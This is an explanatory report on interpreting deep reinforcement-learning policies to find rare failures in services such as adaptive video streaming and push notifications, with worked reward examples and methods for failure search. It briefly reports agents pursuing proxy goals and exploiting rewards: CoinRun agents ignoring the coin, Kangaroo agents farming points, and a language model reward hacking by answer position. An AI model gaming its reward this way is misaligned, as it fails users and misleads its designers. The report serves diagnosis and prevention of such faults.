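# Interpreting deep reinforcement-learning policies to diagnose rare failures in customer-facing services

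## Neural decision policies in customer-facing services and what counts as a rare failure

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The network makes a choice, the training procedure scores what follows, and choices that lead to high scores become more likely. Several large services now use such networks to decide what a customer gets, such as how sharp a video stream looks or whether a notification appears on their phone. Companies mostly judge these networks by averages over millions of sessions. A network can have a good average and still serve a small number of people very badly, and nobody can tell why just by looking at its internal numbers. Interpretability methods are meant to reveal the reason, so that an engineer or auditor can find and repair the fault.

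### One decision in a video stream

Adaptive bitrate streaming is the easiest example for learning the vocabulary. A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates (amounts of data per second of video). A higher bitrate gives a sharper picture and a larger file. The player downloads the chunks in order into a buffer, a reserve of video waiting to play. If the buffer empties, the picture freezes until the next chunk arrives. Before each download, software has to pick a bitrate without knowing how fast the network will be over the next few seconds.

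Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, gave that choice to a neural network. Their test video had 48 chunks of about four seconds each, at six bitrates: 300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 and 4300 kilobits per second (kbps). The *state* is the information the network receives before each choice. It consists of the download speed and download time of each of the last eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at each bitrate, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left and the last bitrate. These make up 25 input variables, as *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) also reports. The *action* is one of the six bitrates. The *policy* is the function from state to action, here the network itself, which outputs a probability for each bitrate. An *episode* is one complete run of decisions, here a viewing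 session.

After each chunk the training procedure computes a *reward*. In the simplest of the three versions that Mao and his co-authors tried, it comes to this:

reward = bitrate − 4.3 × seconds of freezing − size of the change in bitrate since the last chunk

Bitrates are in megabits per second (Mbps), and any change in bitrate, up or down, lowers the score. With a weight of 4.3, one second of freezing cancels the value of a chunk at the top bitrate.

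Suppose the network delivers a steady 2 Mbps, the buffer holds 6 seconds of video, and the last chunk was encoded at 1.85 Mbps. The policy picks 1.85 Mbps for the next chunk, then 4.30, then 1.85 again.

| Chunk | Bitrate (Mbps) | Download time | Freeze | Change in bitrate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 | 3.7 s | 0 s | 0 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 4.30 | 8.6 s | 2.3 s | 2.45 | −8.04 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 3.7 s | 0 s | 2.45 | −0.60 |

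The second chunk contains four seconds of video at 4.30 Mbps, or 17.2 megabits, which took 8.6 seconds to arrive. The buffer held only 6.3 seconds of video by then, so the picture froze for 2.3 seconds and the reward was 4.30 − 9.89 − 2.45 = −8.04. The third chunk also has a negative reward, although 1.85 Mbps was the highest-scoring choice available. A low reward therefore does not mark the step where the mistake happened.

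The *return* is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode. Pensieve discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per chunk, so a reward ten chunks away counts for about 90 percent of its full value. If the session ended after the third chunk, the return from the second chunk onward would be −8.63 for the jump to 4.30 and 3.68 for staying at 1.85. A *Q-value* is the return the system predicts if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy, so accurate Q-values would have ruled out the jump.

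Pensieve trains two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic predicts a single return for each state rather than one for each action, and it is used only to help train the actor. The service can discard the critic after training, but engineers will need it if they later want to check what return it predicted at a step that led to a failure.

Mao and colleagues trained Pensieve entirely in a simulator that replays recorded network speeds and gets through 100 hours of video in ten minutes. They reported average scores 12 to 25 percent above the best existing method. But when *ReForge* (2026) ran several methods in a real browser player on 27 recorded network traces, Pensieve averaged 1.856 against 2.309 for RobustMPC, a hand-designed method that plans a few chunks ahead using a cautious estimate of network speed. Pensieve is therefore no longer the leading policy,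 but it remains a useful example because so many researchers have studied it.

### Where services run such policies

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that field applications outside games, robotics and language-model training are rare, and that few are adequately documented. The best-described application is Facebook's. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2019) presents the company's platform for training reinforcement-learning policies and the policy it used for push notifications.

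For each candidate notification, that policy has two actions, send or drop. The state describes the person and the notification. The reward counts later interactions and activity on Facebook, less a penalty for each notification sent. The policy is a deep Q-network, a network that directly outputs Q-values, here Q(send) and Q(drop). The system converts the difference between them to a number between 0 and 1 with a logistic function, and sends the notification if the result reaches a threshold. In a hypothetical case where Q(send) is 2.0 and Q(drop) is 1.6, the result is 0.60, which would pass a threshold of 0.55. A separate controller keeps adjusting the threshold so that the system sends about as often as its predecessor did, so whether a person gets a notification depends on this controller as well as the network.

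Horizon's logs record the state, the available actions, the action taken and the probability that the system gave it. Facebook used them to estimate how a new policy would perform before deploying it to users, and retrained the live policy daily on the data it produced. The logs also contain much of what an investigator would want after a complaint. According to Gauci and colleagues, the policy performed significantly better than the click-predicting system it replaced. Facebook trained a second deep Q-network for notifications to page administrators, and its 360-degree video team used Horizon to choose bitrates.

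In *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*, Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe two generations of LinkedIn's notification policy. The first, a deployed policy, learned Q-values from logged data. Its successor takes a desired return as an input and predicts the action that goes with it, and it raised user sessions by 0.72 percent. They criticized the older approach for its limited explainability, unstable training and hard-to-reproduce results.

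*Learning in situ* (2019) tested Pensieve with real viewers on Puffer, a site that streams live television. The move changed the policy's inputs. The researchers set the video length to 24 hours so that the policy would not act as though the programme were about to end, and they could not get it to use the actual size of each chunk, only the stream's average bitrate. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* that Facebook's streaming policy, which engineers turned into a linear rule before release, ran for a week over more than 30 million sessions. For Microsoft Teams, Khairy, Mittag and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation*, trained a network on about a million logged calls to estimate how much data a connection can carry. In a live comparison, it cut the share of calls that users rated poor by 11.41 percent,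 and it now runs in the product for millions of people a day.

Recommendation systems have the largest audiences. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a model at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that generates recommendations much as a language model generates words, and is trained partly with reinforcement learning. It handles about a quarter of the requests in Kuaishou's main apps. *OneLive* (2026) describes a related model for live streams that serves 400 million users daily. Gains vary a good deal with the baseline. In a test on 40 million users, *RecoMind* (2025) reports 8.85 percent more videos watched than under a policy that looked one step ahead. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a 0.131 percent rise in watch time on Kuaishou's short-video feed and treats that as a real success.

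Ride dispatch and pricing systems can use reinforcement learning without having a neural network make the decisions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the dispatcher at the ride-hailing company DiDi learns a table of how much future income each location is worth to a driver, and a conventional matching algorithm then assigns the trips. Earlier versions used a network in place of the table. In a newer DiDi system, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested live in five cities in *GenMatch*, a network assigns the trips. It learns by imitating assignments that ended in completed trips, so it is a borderline case for this report. For pricing, the survey's field case is a 2018 experiment at the online marketplace Tmall, where deep RL policies set the real prices of thousands of products.

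Other work on the same services still relies on simulation. *One Step is Enough* (2025) dispatches 1,000 simulated vehicles using trip records from Manhattan, and Shi (2025), in *Order Acquisition Under Competitive Pressure*, built a market simulator for a policy that sets ride-hailing coupons. Such results provide some evidence about a training method but little about rare failures among customers, because a simulator can only produce the situations its builders put into it.

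The newest deployments are service agents built on language models and trained partly by reinforcement learning, which talk to customers and act on their accounts. Their actions are sentences and account changes, so they have far more options than a policy that chooses among six bitrates.

In most documented cases, the learned policy has a narrow role. YouTube's policy, for example, nominates candidate videos, and a separate model decides which of them reach the page. So a customer's bad experience may start in the policy or in other parts of the system.

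### What counts as a rare failure

A rare failure is an outcome that harms a user but occurs in so small a share of episodes that it barely affects average scores. To apply this definition, a service's operators need a severity threshold, stated in terms a customer would recognise, such as a freeze of more than 30 seconds or a refund that never arrives. They also need a frequency, the share of episodes that cross that threshold. The reward is a poor substitute for the severity threshold because it is the designers' approximation of what customers want, and a policy can earn a high reward while doing something the designers never thought to penalise.

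On a streaming service with 10 million sessions a day, a fault that strikes one session in 100,000 would affect 100 people a day, if each has one session, and about 36,500 in a year. If the fault freezes the picture for a minute, Pensieve's formula subtracts 258 points from the session's score, or 5.4 points per chunk over 48 chunks, a disastrous result for that viewer. Averaged over 100,000 sessions, the penalty lowers the service-wide score by about 0.00005 points per chunk. The gap between Pensieve and RobustMPC in the browser test was roughly 0.45, some 8,000 times as large.

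Ordinary testing would probably miss the fault as well. Pensieve's test set contained about 400 network traces, and a fault at this rate has a 0.4 percent chance of appearing at least once in 400 sessions. Even that figure assumes that the traces resemble real traffic. Mao and colleagues kept only recordings with an average speed below 6 Mbps and a minimum above 0.2 Mbps, to exclude sessions where the choice of bitrate was trivial or hopeless. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it means that no test covered a viewer whose connection drops to 0.1 Mbps, where even the smallest chunk takes about 12 seconds to arrive. A week of live traffic on the scale of Facebook's test would contain around 300 of these failures, but an engineer comparing averages would not notice them.

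Measured data show the same effect in less extreme cases. When Facebook's engineers simulated replacing the network with a linear rule, stalling got worse by 0.8 percent on average and by 8.9 percent at the 95th percentile. In DiDi's two-week trial, driver income rose 1.342 percent overall but fell 0.739 percent in one of the five cities. A single average hides both losses, though neither is strictly a rare failure. Microsoft's measure for Teams, the share of calls that users rate as poor, is more suitable because it counts bad outcomes directly, but it does not distinguish a mildly poor call from a useless one.

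The policy does not cause every bad outcome. If a viewer's connection drops for two minutes, the picture will freeze whatever bitrate the policy chooses. The session still counts as a bad outcome, but retraining the policy would not have prevented the freeze.

### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

How hard a failure is to diagnose depends partly on whether engineers decide, before training, to restrict the policy to a form that a person can follow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a Chinese budget hotel chain that did this. The chain's policy uses the booking period and the revenue per room so far to recommend an average discount of 10, 20 or 30 percent, so the whole policy fits in a table that a manager can read. In a pilot at five hotels, revenue per available room rose 11.8 percent. Meta's advertising bidder also has a restricted form. Neural networks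 assist during training, but the company deploys only a formula with a couple of dozen adjustable numbers.

The alternative is to train an unrestricted network and explain it afterwards. In *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs) to imitate Pensieve. They argue that network operators want to know which inputs lead to which outputs and have little use for explanations of individual neurons.

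The hotel table sets the discount directly, so a person who reads it is reading the policy itself. An explanation made afterwards is separate from the policy and can misdescribe it. A tree that matches the network in 99 states out of 100 could disagree with it in every state where a one-in-100,000 fault occurs. If the service deploys the tree in place of the network, this mismatch no longer matters, but how well the tree serves customers does. A table with three discounts cannot react to much, and a readable policy can still be a bad one, but someone can point to the faulty entry.

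An investigator looking into a failed session must answer much the same questions whichever kind of policy is running. How many other sessions failed in the same way, and what do they have in common? At which decision did the session go wrong, and would a different action there have prevented the failure? What state did the policy receive at that point, were the inputs correct, and which of them drove the choice? What return did the system predict, and how far off was it? Does the fault lie in the network, in a reward that favored the wrong behavior, in training data that lacked the situation, or in a component outside the policy, such as Horizon's threshold? After a change, has the failure gone, have new ones appeared elsewhere, and could a second person check all this from the records?

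## Why a neural policy is hard to inspect

An engineer could answer most of these questions about an ordinary program by reading its source code and stepping through the failed session. Neither method works well on a neural policy, for several reasons, and a single failure can involve more than one of them.

### The weights contain no rules

Hand-written programs and learned policies can both control Internet congestion, so they can be compared directly. A computer that sends data has to choose a sending rate without knowing the capacity of the link, and if it sends too fast, the network drops packets. CUBIC, the default method in Linux, cuts its rate after any loss, and an engineer who sees a slow connection can point to that rule. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2019) describes Aurora, a neural policy trained for the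 same task. On a 30 Mbps link that dropped 1 percent of packets at random, CUBIC left part of the capacity unused, while Aurora kept utilization high. Aurora evidently responds differently to random losses and to losses caused by congestion, but nobody wrote that distinction as a rule, and no part of the neural network is labeled with it.

Aurora's network is tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a curve that flattens at both ends. If the input covers ten time intervals with three measurements each, the policy consists of about 1,500 numbers. Reading them would not help much, because the effect of each weight depends on the state. Changing a weight does almost nothing when the unit's sum falls on a flat part of the curve, but the same change could alter the action in another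 state. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024) note in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* that breakpoints, which pause a program so that a developer can examine it, don't help here. The agent learned its decision logic by interacting with its environment, so there is no line of code to pause at.

### The reason for an action lies in what follows it

Sending data more slowly reduces throughput now but may prevent a full queue a moment later. Jay and his co-authors tested how much Aurora's learning depends on future rewards by changing the discount factor. At 0.99 Aurora learned quickly, and at 0.5 it eventually learned a reasonable policy. At 0, where only the immediate reward counts, it learned nothing useful, although that run ended early because it exceeded its time budget. A list of the inputs at the moment of a failure therefore gives only part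 of the explanation. The action also depends on what tended to happen next during training, which the policy network does not output alongside the action.

Some systems include a world model, a second network that predicts the next state. Engineers can run it forward to forecast where a series of actions would lead. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, suggested that these forecasts could help explain what a policy's actions are meant to achieve. But *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined the world models of five agents separately from their policies and found that strong players could have weak models. The same gap was widespread across 26 Atari games. When an agent plays well despite poor forecasts, those forecasts are an unreliable guide to why its policy acts as it does.

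### One odd action leads to unfamiliar states

A policy's actions help determine which states it reaches next, so late in training it encounters mostly the states that a fairly competent policy reaches. Suppose a streaming policy has an independent 1 percent chance of making an odd choice at each chunk. Over 48 chunks, 38 percent of sessions will contain at least one odd choice. Most of these choices do no harm, but an ill-timed jump to the top bitrate drains the buffer. A policy that normally keeps the buffer full has had little training with an empty one, so its next choice is more likely to be bad as well.

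*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a chain of this kind in a maze game. The agent collects keys, uses them to open chests, and earns a reward only for the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good habit. In testing the researchers reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. The game displays unused keys in a corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent tried to collect those images for the rest of the episode, leaving chests unopened. Having so many unused keys would have been unusual in training. Anyone who looked only at the end of the episode would see a baffling fixation on the corner of the screen, although the trouble began with the surplus keys.

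### Training favours the average

Training maximises a service's average score, which a rare fault barely changes, so it can end up selecting a policy that has the fault over one that doesn't. Two imaginary policies show how this could happen with Pensieve's simplest reward. Policy A delivers a steady 2 Mbps for 48 chunks and never freezes. Policy B freezes the picture for one minute in one session out of 100,000, but its average reward is higher because it delivers 1 kbps more, a difference no viewer would notice.

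| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of an ordinary session | 96.000 | 96.048 |
| Score of a session with the freeze | none occur | −161.952 |
| Average over all sessions | 96.000 | 96.045 |
| Average over the worst 1 percent | 96.000 | 95.790 |

B has the higher average return. The designers would have to raise the weight on freezing from 4.3 to more than 80 to reverse that, and a policy trained with that weight would probably give everyone a blurrier picture to avoid brief stalls.

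The last row of the table uses a different objective, conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst share of outcomes. Among the worst 1,000 of 100,000 sessions, one frozen session weighs a hundred times as much as it does in the full average, and A scores better. Dulac-Arnold and his co-authors recommend this measure, along with separate scores for each group of users, because a recommender has to work for every user. The effect would be weaker on real traffic than in the table, because many of the worst sessions belong to people with very poor connections, whom neither policy can help much.

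The network also has few examples of rare situations to learn from. Langosco and colleagues trained most of their agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so a one-in-100,000 situation would appear in about one of them.

### Cues that merely accompanied success

A policy may do well in training for a reason that stops holding later. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the policy remains competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and is rewarded for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then moved it to random places. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so it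 was impossible to tell from the training score which goal the agents had learned. When 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the failure became much less common.

Like Pensieve, these agents also had a critic, which had learned something different. Its predictions were highest at the end of a level and hardly changed when a coin was present, and attribution maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. When the researchers made that wall passable, the critic's prediction peaked just in front of it, but the policy continued through it in all 114 cases. An engineer who inferred the policy's goal from the critic's output would therefore have been wrong.

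Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. It compares two explanations of a recorded sequence of states and actions, written τ. One is that an agent pursuing some reward R produced it. The other is that a "device" d produced it, a fixed set of responses with no goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ over R of p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ over d of p(τ | d) × prior(d)

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when p_agent exceeds p_device on average and the reward is low. In a small grid world with scripted behaviour, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was at work when the behaviour headed for the goal's old location, and 0.07 when it mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition does not specify what counts as low reward. A service would have to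 choose that number itself, much as it has to choose a severity threshold for rare failures.

Later experiments tested ways to prevent the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun result and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that continued learning on the test levels, without any reward information from them, also learned to pursue the coin. The fault also occurs outside games. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a language model trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A learned to choose answers by position.

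*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses average return to analyze how much variety in training levels is enough. A training level is revealing if pursuing the wrong goal there reduces reward. If a fraction α of the levels are revealing and all returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α on average. Real training stops short of the best possible average by some amount ε. Whenever α ≤ ε, the wrong-goal policy scores well enough that training could produce it.

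The theorem shows only that this can happen, but it did happen in their experiments. In two of three maze tasks, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 percent of levels were revealing, and in the third the threshold was about 1 percent. A situation that occurs once in 100,000 sessions is at least a thousand times rarer. The researchers also tried methods that concentrate training on levels with high *regret*, the gap between the policy's return and the best achievable one. These methods generally produced the right goal even when revealing levels were much rarer. The strongest version worked at every nonzero share they tested, down to 0.001 percent, but it required calculating the best achievable return exactly. When it used an estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary training on the task with keys and chests.

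It is also hard to guess which cue a network will pick up. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89 percent of the time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted through a second stage with a different goal. If this holds outside mazes, a service's network may keep some of its old behaviour after it is retrained with a new reward. However, Brown and Young could predict much of what their agents preferred from the training history, using a model with only a few variables.

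### The Pong agents that watched the wrong paddle

Researchers deliberately built a misleading correlation into CoinRun, but Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, already had one. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose policies end in a readable decision tree. The tree for Pong compared the height of the agent's paddle with that of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball. In 100,000 frames of random play, the researchers found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball. The paddle is also the steadier signal, because the ball flickers on the screen.

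To test whether ordinary deep networks used the same shortcut, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Networks that normally scored well dropped to the level of random play. Maps of the important parts of the image had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is where a sensible player would look. The researchers fixed the tree-based agent by removing the opponent from its inputs and retraining it, and it then played well whether or not the opponent was visible. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball also seemed to use the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position.

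*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to other Atari games, mostly using easier variations. In one variation of Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road, the cars stand still. About 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the original and a variation. They scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them. These results show that a high score in the training environment is weak evidence that a policy uses the cues its designers had in mind. They do not measure how common shortcuts are, because the researchers chose variations on which most agents were already doing badly.

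### What live services add

Games at least show the agent most of what matters, and researchers can restart them as often as they like. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester list nine challenges that real systems pose:

1. The policy has to learn from fixed logs that a different policy produced.
2. It has to learn on the live system from limited samples.
3. The states and actions are numerous and often continuous.
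4. There are safety limits that it should never, or hardly ever, break.
5. The system observes its situation only in part, and conditions may shift.
6. The reward is unspecified, has several competing parts, or has to take risk into account.
7. The operators want explanations.
8. Decisions have to arrive in real time.
9. Observations, actions or rewards may be delayed.

The follow-up paper *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) analysed how each challenge affects learning algorithms and released test environments that reproduce these challenges.

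The fifth challenge is that the cause of a failure may be missing from the policy's input, where no inspection of the network can find it. A recommender's input doesn't include the user's state of mind, and a streaming player's input doesn't show that a viewer's train is about to enter a tunnel. If two viewers have the same recent download speeds and the same buffer, the policy receives the same state and gives them the same bitrate probabilities. The resulting choice may suit almost everyone in that state but fail the viewer on the train, even though none of the network's weights is faulty.

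Logs are a poor substitute for a simulator. Importance sampling, a common way to evaluate a new policy from old logs, multiplies each logged outcome by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. Suppose the old notification policy sent a message in some state 1 percent of the time and the new one would send it 90 percent of the time. The outcome of each logged send is then multiplied by 90, so the estimate depends on only a few people. If the old policy never sent a message in that state, the logs contain no evidence about what would have happened. Dulac-Arnold et al. warn that violations of safety limits are especially scarce in logs. Feedback can also arrive late. It may take weeks to find out whether a recommendation was good.

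A simulator's omissions can matter in ways that are hard to foresee. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora on simulated links of 1.2 to 6 Mbps with delays of 50 to 500 milliseconds. It worked well at 128 Mbps, more than twenty times the highest speed in training, but badly at a delay of 1 millisecond. The simulator had left out the noise that real packet processing adds, which is about a millisecond. That is negligible when the delay is long but as large as the delay itself on a 1-millisecond link.

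### Faults in the training code

The training code may also contain bugs, which can be hard to notice because the program usually keeps running. Suppose an engineer trains a streaming policy to predict Q-values. For each step, the code computes a target equal to the reward plus 0.99 times the predicted return from the next state. The last chunk has no next state, so its target should be the reward alone, say 1.85. If the code fails to mark the end of the session, it still adds a predicted return, and with a steady reward of 1.85 the target climbs towards 185. The network then learns from incorrect targets, and no error message appears.

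Bouchoucha and colleagues built RLExplorer to catch such faults during training. The tool records rewards, actions, weights and other data, and warns the developer about suspicious patterns. An agent that keeps repeating the same sequence of actions may be stuck on a mediocre strategy, and one whose choices suddenly lose their randomness may have stopped exploring. Ordinary monitoring is less informative in reinforcement learning than in other machine learning. The training data change as the agent changes, the error that the network minimises need not fall as performance improves, and results vary so much between runs that developers usually need several to draw a conclusion. On 11 faulty programs from the programming forum Stack Overflow, RLExplorer diagnosed the fault in 83 percent of cases. In a study with 15 practitioners, people found 3.6 times as many faults with the tool as by hand.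 But programs posted on a help forum tend to have visible problems, and a bug that barely affects average performance but hurts a few customers would be harder to catch.

When a bug makes code compute something its programmers did not intend, they can correct the code and retrain. The failure in CoinRun came instead from what the training levels had in common. The code and the reward were correct, so a code review would have found nothing, and retraining with other random seeds gave the same failure.

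A badly chosen reward can also cause failures, and a simple first check is to compute the reward that the failed episode earned. In the Atari game Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo is supposed to rescue her joey, Delfosse and colleagues found that agents stayed at the bottom punching monkeys because this earned more points. A high reward in a failed episode, as in Kangaroo, suggests that the reward is at fault. In CoinRun, the failed episodes scored badly by the designers' own measure, which suggests a problem with the training data or the network instead.

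### Some policies turn out to be simple

A neural policy can be easier to inspect than its size suggests. A network with thousands of weights may compute something close to a straight line or a short list of rules, and plotting its actions against its inputs makes this visible. Facebook's engineers found their streaming policy close enough to linear to replace it with a formula. Jay and colleagues cite earlier work in which purely linear policies performed well on simulated robot-control tasks. The tree-based agents of Delfosse and colleagues scored about as well as or better than deep networks on nine Atari games, and the researchers discovered the Pong shortcut by reading one of the trees.

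How simple a policy can be depends on the task. For congestion control, Jay and colleagues found that linear models did noticeably worse than a network with a single layer. The Atari trees also had simplified inputs. A nearly perfect extractor read the positions of objects from the game's memory, and people removed inputs that they considered irrelevant. A streaming policy has an advantage over an Atari agent here because its inputs are already named quantities, such as download speed and buffer level, but a recommender that works from long lists of learned features lacks this advantage.

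Plots can miss rare failures. Pensieve has 25 input variables, and a chart of bitrate against buffer level and recent speed holds the other 23 fixed at chosen values. The chart may show a sensible rule even if the policy fails at values that nobody thought to plot.

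## Finding the cases that fail

To explain a failure, an engineer first needs a failed session to examine. The simplest way to get one is to run the policy under ordinary conditions and wait for it to fail.

### How many clean runs are enough

If episodes are independent and a policy fails in each with probability p, the chance that n episodes all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−pn) when p is small. A fault that occurs in one episode in 100,000 therefore has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 100,000 episodes. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so n episodes without a failure put a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. An engineer who wants to show with that confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 needs about 300,000 episodes without a failure. If one of the n episodes fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

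Finding no failures on Pensieve's test set of about 400 network traces would rule out only failure rates above 0.75 percent, or one session in 133. Ruling out rates above one in 100,000 would take 300,000 sessions without a failure. Pensieve's simulator could run that many in about 27 hours, so computing time is not the main obstacle. The formula assumes that each session is an independent sample of the conditions customers meet. Replaying the same 400 traces 750 times each would produce 300,000 sessions but add little evidence beyond the first 400.

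Testing for rare failures becomes expensive when each run is slow or needs supervision. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to show that the car was worth selling.

### Learning where to look from weaker versions

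Uesato and colleagues wanted to find failures with far fewer runs. They trained five agents to drive a simulated racing car and five to control a simulated humanoid robot. The car fails if it hits a wall, and the robot fails if it falls over. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the agent's entire training took.

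An obvious idea is to train a classifier to recognise dangerous starting conditions, but an agent that almost never fails gives the classifier almost nothing to learn from. The same agent failed much more often earlier in its training, and the training program had already run those episodes. The method uses them as follows:

1. For each training episode, record the starting condition (the shape of the track or the robot's initial pose), how far training had progressed, how much random noise the program was adding to the actions, and whether the episode failed.
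2. Discard the earliest episodes, when the agent failed very often.
3. Train a second network, f, to predict the probability of failure from the other recorded values.
4. Set the training stage to "finished" and score a large batch of new starting conditions. This is cheap because no episode has to run.
5. Run the finished agent on the highest-scoring condition in the batch. If it succeeds, draw a new batch and try again.

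With batches of 1,000 conditions, the median search on the driving task found a crash in 5 episodes, against about 1,000 for random testing, or 198 times fewer. On the humanoid task, with batches of 10,000, the median was 33 episodes against 110,000, or 3,100 times fewer. Search time fell by less because the predictor takes time to train. A humanoid search took 76 minutes instead of 77 hours, and training the predictor took 70 of those minutes.

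They also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had failed in training. That took a median of 10,000 episodes on the humanoid task, and for one agent it found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those conditions but still failed in others.

### From one failure to a failure rate

A search of this kind deliberately picks bad conditions, so the share of its runs that fail is far higher than customers would experience. Importance sampling, the same reweighting that engineers use to judge a new policy from old logs, can also correct for this choice of starting conditions. The tester draws starting conditions x from a chosen distribution q instead of the natural distribution p, and estimates the failure rate as

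estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ W(xₜ) × Cₜ, where W(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Cₜ is 1 if run t failed and 0 if it did not. If q makes a condition 50 times as common as it is in real use, a failure under that condition counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is right on average for any q that does not exclude a condition in which the agent can fail.

The choice of q affects how much the estimate varies from one test campaign to the next. Uesato and colleagues show that the variance is lowest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x), where f(x) is the true probability of failure from condition x. The square root appears because the outcome is still partly chance once the starting condition is fixed. When f is small, the standard deviation of the outcome is about √f, and conditions whose outcomes vary more need proportionally more runs.

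The true f is unknown, so the method substitutes the learned predictor. The tester draws ordinary conditions and keeps each one with probability √f(x). Each failure then has the weight Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f over a large number of ordinary conditions. An invented streaming service with two kinds of session shows the effect:

| | Unstable connection | Ordinary connection |
|---|---|---|
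| Share of real sessions | 1% | 99% |
| Probability of failure | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| √f | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Share of test runs | 34% | 66% |
| Weight of one failure | 0.03 | 1.49 |

The true failure rate is 2.6 in 100,000. Random testing would use 99 percent of its runs on sessions that almost never fail. The reweighted test needs about one twelfth as many runs as random testing for the same precision.

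Uesato and colleagues counted the runs needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three, 95 percent of the time. The guided test needed 750 runs on the driving task, compared with 11,000 for random testing, and 15,000 on the humanoid task, compared with 510,000. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so those 36 could not be ranked. The guided test picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked. Reliability had not risen steadily during training, so deploying the last version would have been a poor choice.

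### When weaker versions fail differently

This approach assumes that the weaker versions fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. The predictor has to identify which conditions are dangerous, but it need not get the size of the risk right. If it overstates every probability tenfold, the ranking of conditions and the distribution q stay the same. But if a fault appears only late in the agent's training, the predictor has no examples of it to learn from and gives low scores to the conditions that cause it, so the search rarely or never tries them.

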